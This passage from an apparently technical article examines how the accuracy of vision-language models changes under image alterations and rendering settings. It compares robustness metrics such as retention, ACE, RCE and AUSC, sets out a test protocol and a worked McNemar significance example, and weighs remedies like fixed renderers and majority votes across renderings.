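| GPT-5.2 | 71.8 | 87.6 | 71.7 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 78.2 | 89.2 | 62.4 | 48.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.5 | 91.2 | 73.8 | 40.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 61.5 | 94.1 | 65.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.4 | 92.1 | 63.2 | 31.2 |
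| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 with GPT-5.1 | 26.4 | 98.2 | 80.5 | 21.2 |

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had the highest clean accuracy of all 18 systems on these images but fell 12.7 points behind Gemini under its worst condition. The last row shows that high retention alone doesn't make a system good. The transcribing system kept 98.2% of its accuracy on average, but its accuracy was very low to begin with.

Retention can fall even when a model improves. Cheng and colleagues asked three models to reason step by step, which raised clean accuracy on these images by 5 to 27 points, but Qwen3-VL-8B's worst-case retention dropped from 63.2% to 59.4%. Even if its clean accuracy rose by only 5 points, the smallest gain among the three, its lowest accuracy would have risen from 31.2% to 32.3%.

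Worst-case retention averaged 82.6% on the documents and everyday text and 67.6% on the charts, tables and diagrams. Cheng and colleagues think the charts, tables and diagrams depend more on fine visual cues. Letter size could also contribute, because the researchers set the amount of damage in pixels. The colour shift moves the red, green and blue layers by 3 to 5 pixels, which is up to half the height of a 10-pixel capital but at most a sixth of a 30-pixel one. If the charts had smaller lettering than the documents, the same setting would damage them more.

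These figures also overstate how much accuracy drops in everyday use. The researchers chose the five alterations from 18 candidates in a pilot study of 100 questions and six models, partly because these five hurt accuracy and showed clear differences between models.

### Measures that rank models differently

Retention needs a clean baseline. Li and colleagues, who built Res-Bench, instead measured how much accuracy moves from one image size to the next. For accuracies A₁ to A_n at n sizes, their absolute continuous error (ACE) and relative continuous error (RCE) are

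ACE = |A₂ − A₁| + |A₃ − A₂| + … + |A_n − A_{n−1}|,

RCE = ACE / average accuracy.

A lower ACE is supposed to mean greater robustness, but if accuracy rises steadily as the images become readable, ACE equals the whole rise. The next table splits the published ACE values into the accuracy gain from the smallest image size to the largest and the remainder, which comes from accuracy rising and falling between sizes.

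| Res-Bench (percentage points) | ACE | Gain from smallest to largest size | Back-and-forth movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 29.9 | 23.7 | 6.2 |
| Kimi-VL | 22.6 | 20.4 | 2.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 15.9 | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 10.9 | 7.1 | 3.8 |

LLaVA-OneVision is more robust than MiniCPM-o-2.6 as measured by ACE, although MiniCPM's accuracy never fell as the images got larger. Much of the robustness that Li and colleagues attribute to tiling models reflects the fact that those models gain less accuracy from higher resolution.

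Even the back-and-forth movement may be mostly chance. Suppose that true accuracy is the same at every size, but 5% of the 1,200 answers flip at random between neighbouring sizes. Each step then moves the score by about half a point on average, and eleven steps add nearly 6 points to ACE. ACE values from tests with different numbers of sizes or questions are therefore not directly comparable.

A weak model can score well on ACE because it has little accuracy to lose. Li and colleagues suspect this happened with mPLUG-Owl3, whose accuracy averaged only 38.5%. RCE, which divides ACE by average accuracy, does not correct for this, since mPLUG-Owl3 also has the lowest RCE.

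Schild and de Melo calculated several measures for the same ten models, and the rankings conflict. AUSC, their own measure, is the average share of originally correct answers that stay correct after the changes.

| | Qwen2-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B | More robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original images (%) | 44.8 | 62.7 | |
| ACE (points, lower is better) | 7.8 | 10.9 | Qwen2-VL-2B |
| RCE (lower is better) | 0.191 | 0.195 | Qwen2-VL-2B, barely |
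| Harmful flips (% of all questions) | 9.7 | 12.1 | Qwen2-VL-2B |
| AUSC (%, higher is better) | 79.3 | 81.6 | Qwen3-VL-8B |

They attribute the reversal to ACE tracking local changes rather than retention over the whole range. Judging by the flip rates, a simpler reason may be that Qwen3-VL-8B had more right answers to lose. It lost 19% of its originally correct answers to harmful flips, compared with 22% for Qwen2-VL-2B. Counting helpful flips too, the larger model averaged about 57% accuracy on the altered images and the smaller one 42%. A developer who wants as many right answers as possible would choose the larger model regardless of ACE.

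The abbreviation RCE is also confusing because Saxena and colleagues use it for relative corruption error, the loss of accuracy divided by visual gain. They also report mean corruption error, which compares a model's error rate on altered images with that of a reference model. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-4B has a lower relative corruption error than Qwen3-VL-8B (3.9% against 5.2%) but a higher mean corruption error (77.5% against 70.8%), mainly because it makes more errors on unaltered images.

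No single index settles such cases. If researchers report the accuracy under each condition and the numbers of harmful and helpful flips, readers can calculate the measure that fits their purpose.

### Changes that should leave the answer alone

A changed answer is evidence of fragility only if the correct answer stayed the same and the image still supports it. Saxena and colleagues found that flipping MMBench images left to right lowered scores by 6.9 points, flipping them upside down by 10.3 and inverting their colours by 10.1. They call mirroring and colour inversion trivial transformations, but mirroring a photo changes which of two people stands on the left, and inverting its colours changes the colour of a car. A model that describes the altered picture accurately would lose points on questions about these details. Cheng and colleagues dealt with a related problem by leaving out pixelation,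 which had reduced performance most in their pilot study, because it made the characters unrecognisable.

For documents, the expected result depends on what the change does to the text that the question needs.

| Change to the image | What a reliable model should do |
|---|---|
| Wider or narrower blank margins, with all text still legible | Give the same answer |
| Higher or lower DPI, with all text still legible | Give the same answer |
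| PNG replaced by a light JPEG | Give the same answer |
| Crop that keeps the title, headings, units and notes | Give the same answer |
| Crop that cuts off the unit of a figure | Give the number and say that the unit is missing |
| DPI so low that the relevant footnote is illegible | Say that it cannot read the footnote |
| Mirrored page or inverted colours | Depends on the question |

The fifth and sixth rows test whether a model detects missing evidence, so they need their own reference answers. If a tester scores them against the original answers, a model that guesses the missing unit will score higher than one that reports that it is missing. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg found in *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) that whether a model follows or refuses text in an image can depend on how legible the text is, so safety tests also need more than one rendering.

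### Setting up a test

Two people who render the same PDF at 300 DPI may get different images, because a PDF can define several page boxes, including a media box for the whole sheet and a crop box for the part that viewers display. If the media box is a full Letter page and the crop box is 8 by 10.5 inches, rendering the media box produces 2550 by 3300 pixels and rendering the crop box produces 2400 by 3150. A tester therefore has to record every setting that affects the pixels.

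| Setting | What to record | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Page box | Media box, crop box or another | Visible content and image size |
| Margins and crop | Position of all four edges, in pixels | Surroundings, letter size after shrinking, position on the patch grid |
| Resolution | DPI and final width and height | Letter size |
| Resampling filter | Its name, such as nearest-neighbour or bicubic | Sharpness of thin strokes after a resize |
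| File format | PNG, or JPEG with its quality setting | Compression marks around letters |
| Service | Model version, detail setting and date | Size limit and automatic resizing |

The number of image tokens the service reports belongs in the same record. If that number differs between two runs that should be identical, the service may have changed how it resizes images.

The tester picks one rendering as the baseline and changes one setting at a time. A crop can enlarge the letters as well as remove blank space, so to separate the two effects, the tester can add a cropped version with the text shrunk to its former size. If letter size explains the effect of the crop, the model should read this version as well as it reads the full page.

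Changing one setting at a time can miss combinations that do extra harm. In a side experiment with GPT-5.1, Cheng and colleagues found that pixelation and snow together lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, while their separate losses added up to 6.6. After testing single changes, it is worth testing the combinations that users will send, such as a low-resolution scan saved as a heavily compressed JPEG.

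Transcription shows whether a change to the image removed legible evidence. In a separate call, the tester asks the model to copy out the words and numbers that the answer depends on, then compares the copy with the original text character by character. A wrong transcript points to a reading problem. If the transcript is right but the answer is wrong, the model more likely failed to find or use the text. The transcription request should not contain the answer, and numbers make a stricter test than sentences.

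Some answers change even when the image does not, as the repeated readings in the eye exam showed. Cheng and colleagues report that GPT-5.1's accuracy on their 482 clean document questions was 60.6% in the main results and 61.6% in the side experiment. The net difference of five questions may be just ordinary variation. A tester should therefore send at least part of the baseline set twice, with the same prompt and settings and at about the same time as the altered images.

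Repeated runs may show no variation when an open model is set to choose the most probable token. In that case, a matched control, like the one-pixel pairs that stay within one visual configuration, is a better baseline because it measures how often a harmless change flips an answer.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a developer asks a model 500 questions about full pages, then asks the same questions after cropping the margins without removing any text.

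| | Right on the crop | Wrong on the crop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the full page | 382 | 18 | 400 |
| Wrong on the full page | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 392 | 108 | 500 |

Accuracy falls from 80.0% to 78.4%, a loss of 1.6 points. But 28 answers, or 5.6%, flip between right and wrong. The remaining 472 say nothing about which version is better, so the exact paired test, known as McNemar's test, uses only the 28 flips. If cropping neither helps nor hurts on balance, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like a fair coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 is

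p = 2 × [C(28, 0) + C(28, 1) + … + C(28, 10)] / 2²⁸ = 0.185,

where C(28, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 28 flips. A split this uneven would turn up by chance in nearly one test in five, so the result does not establish that cropping lowers accuracy. It doesn't show that cropping is harmless either. An approximate 95% interval runs from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 0.5.

Next, the developer sends the full pages again, unchanged, and 10 of the 500 answers (2%) flip. Subtracting this from 5.6% leaves an excess of 3.6 percentage points. Treating the two rates as independent gives a rough 95% interval of 1.2 to 6.0 points, which excludes zero. Both rates come from the same questions, so a more careful analysis would resample the questions.

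The developer can conclude that cropping changes more answers than repetition does. The excess of 3.6 points corresponds to 18 questions, but these are not the same 18 that turned wrong. The subtraction estimates how many flips the crop added but does not identify them, and some of the 28 answers that flipped would have done so without the crop. It also does not show whether the added flips were caused by letter size, position on the patch grid or the missing blank space. The count covers only changes between right and wrong, so it misses cases where one wrong answer replaced another.

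More questions would help. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the split would be 36 to 20 and p would fall just below 0.05. But the calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If ten of them concern one badly rendered page, the answers may all flip together, so the developer should count or resample by page instead. A test of many renderings also needs a stricter threshold. With ten comparisons, the simplest correction requires a p-value below 0.005 for each.

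A developer reporting on several renderings would give the average accuracy, the lowest accuracy (confirmed on new questions), how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and how often answers changed when the same input was repeated.

### Remedies and their costs

A fixed renderer is the easiest remedy. The developer chooses one page box, DPI, filter, crop rule and file format, and keeps the image small enough that the service does not resize it. The same document then always produces the same pixels, which makes errors easier to trace. But any flaw in these settings affects every document. If the renderer makes footnotes too small, the model will miss them on every page, and its consistent answers may look reliable. A fixed renderer also gives no control over photos and scans that arrive at a poor resolution, or over a vendor's changes to the model.

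Training a model on several resolutions is meant to make it less sensitive to resolution, but it helped little when Li and colleagues tried it. Overall RCE fell from 0.461 to 0.433, mostly because average accuracy, its denominator, rose. For text recognition, ACE increased slightly, from 1.230 to 1.281. They trained only on spatial scenes, so training on documents might work better. The method also requires access to the model's weights, suitable training data and new tests for abilities that the training may have weakened.

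Developers who use a closed service can send several renderings of each item and compare the answers. In the worked example, comparing the full page with the crop would flag all 28 flips for review. Ten of them are full-page errors that the crop corrects. The other 18 are answers that were already right on the full page, so reviewing them would correct nothing. The remaining 90 full-page errors are also wrong in the crop. The comparison catches those only if the two wrong answers differ, so agreement between renderings does not prove that an answer is right.

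A majority vote among three or more renderings avoids the manual review but also misses errors that the renderings share. It works best when the renderings fail on different questions. If several of them make the footnote illegible, they will all produce the same mistake. Token use grows with the number of images, and at Claude's current limit of 4,784 tokens per image, five full-page renderings take almost 24,000 tokens per question. Developers can avoid most of this by using extra renderings only where an error would be expensive, such as for payment amounts or account numbers.
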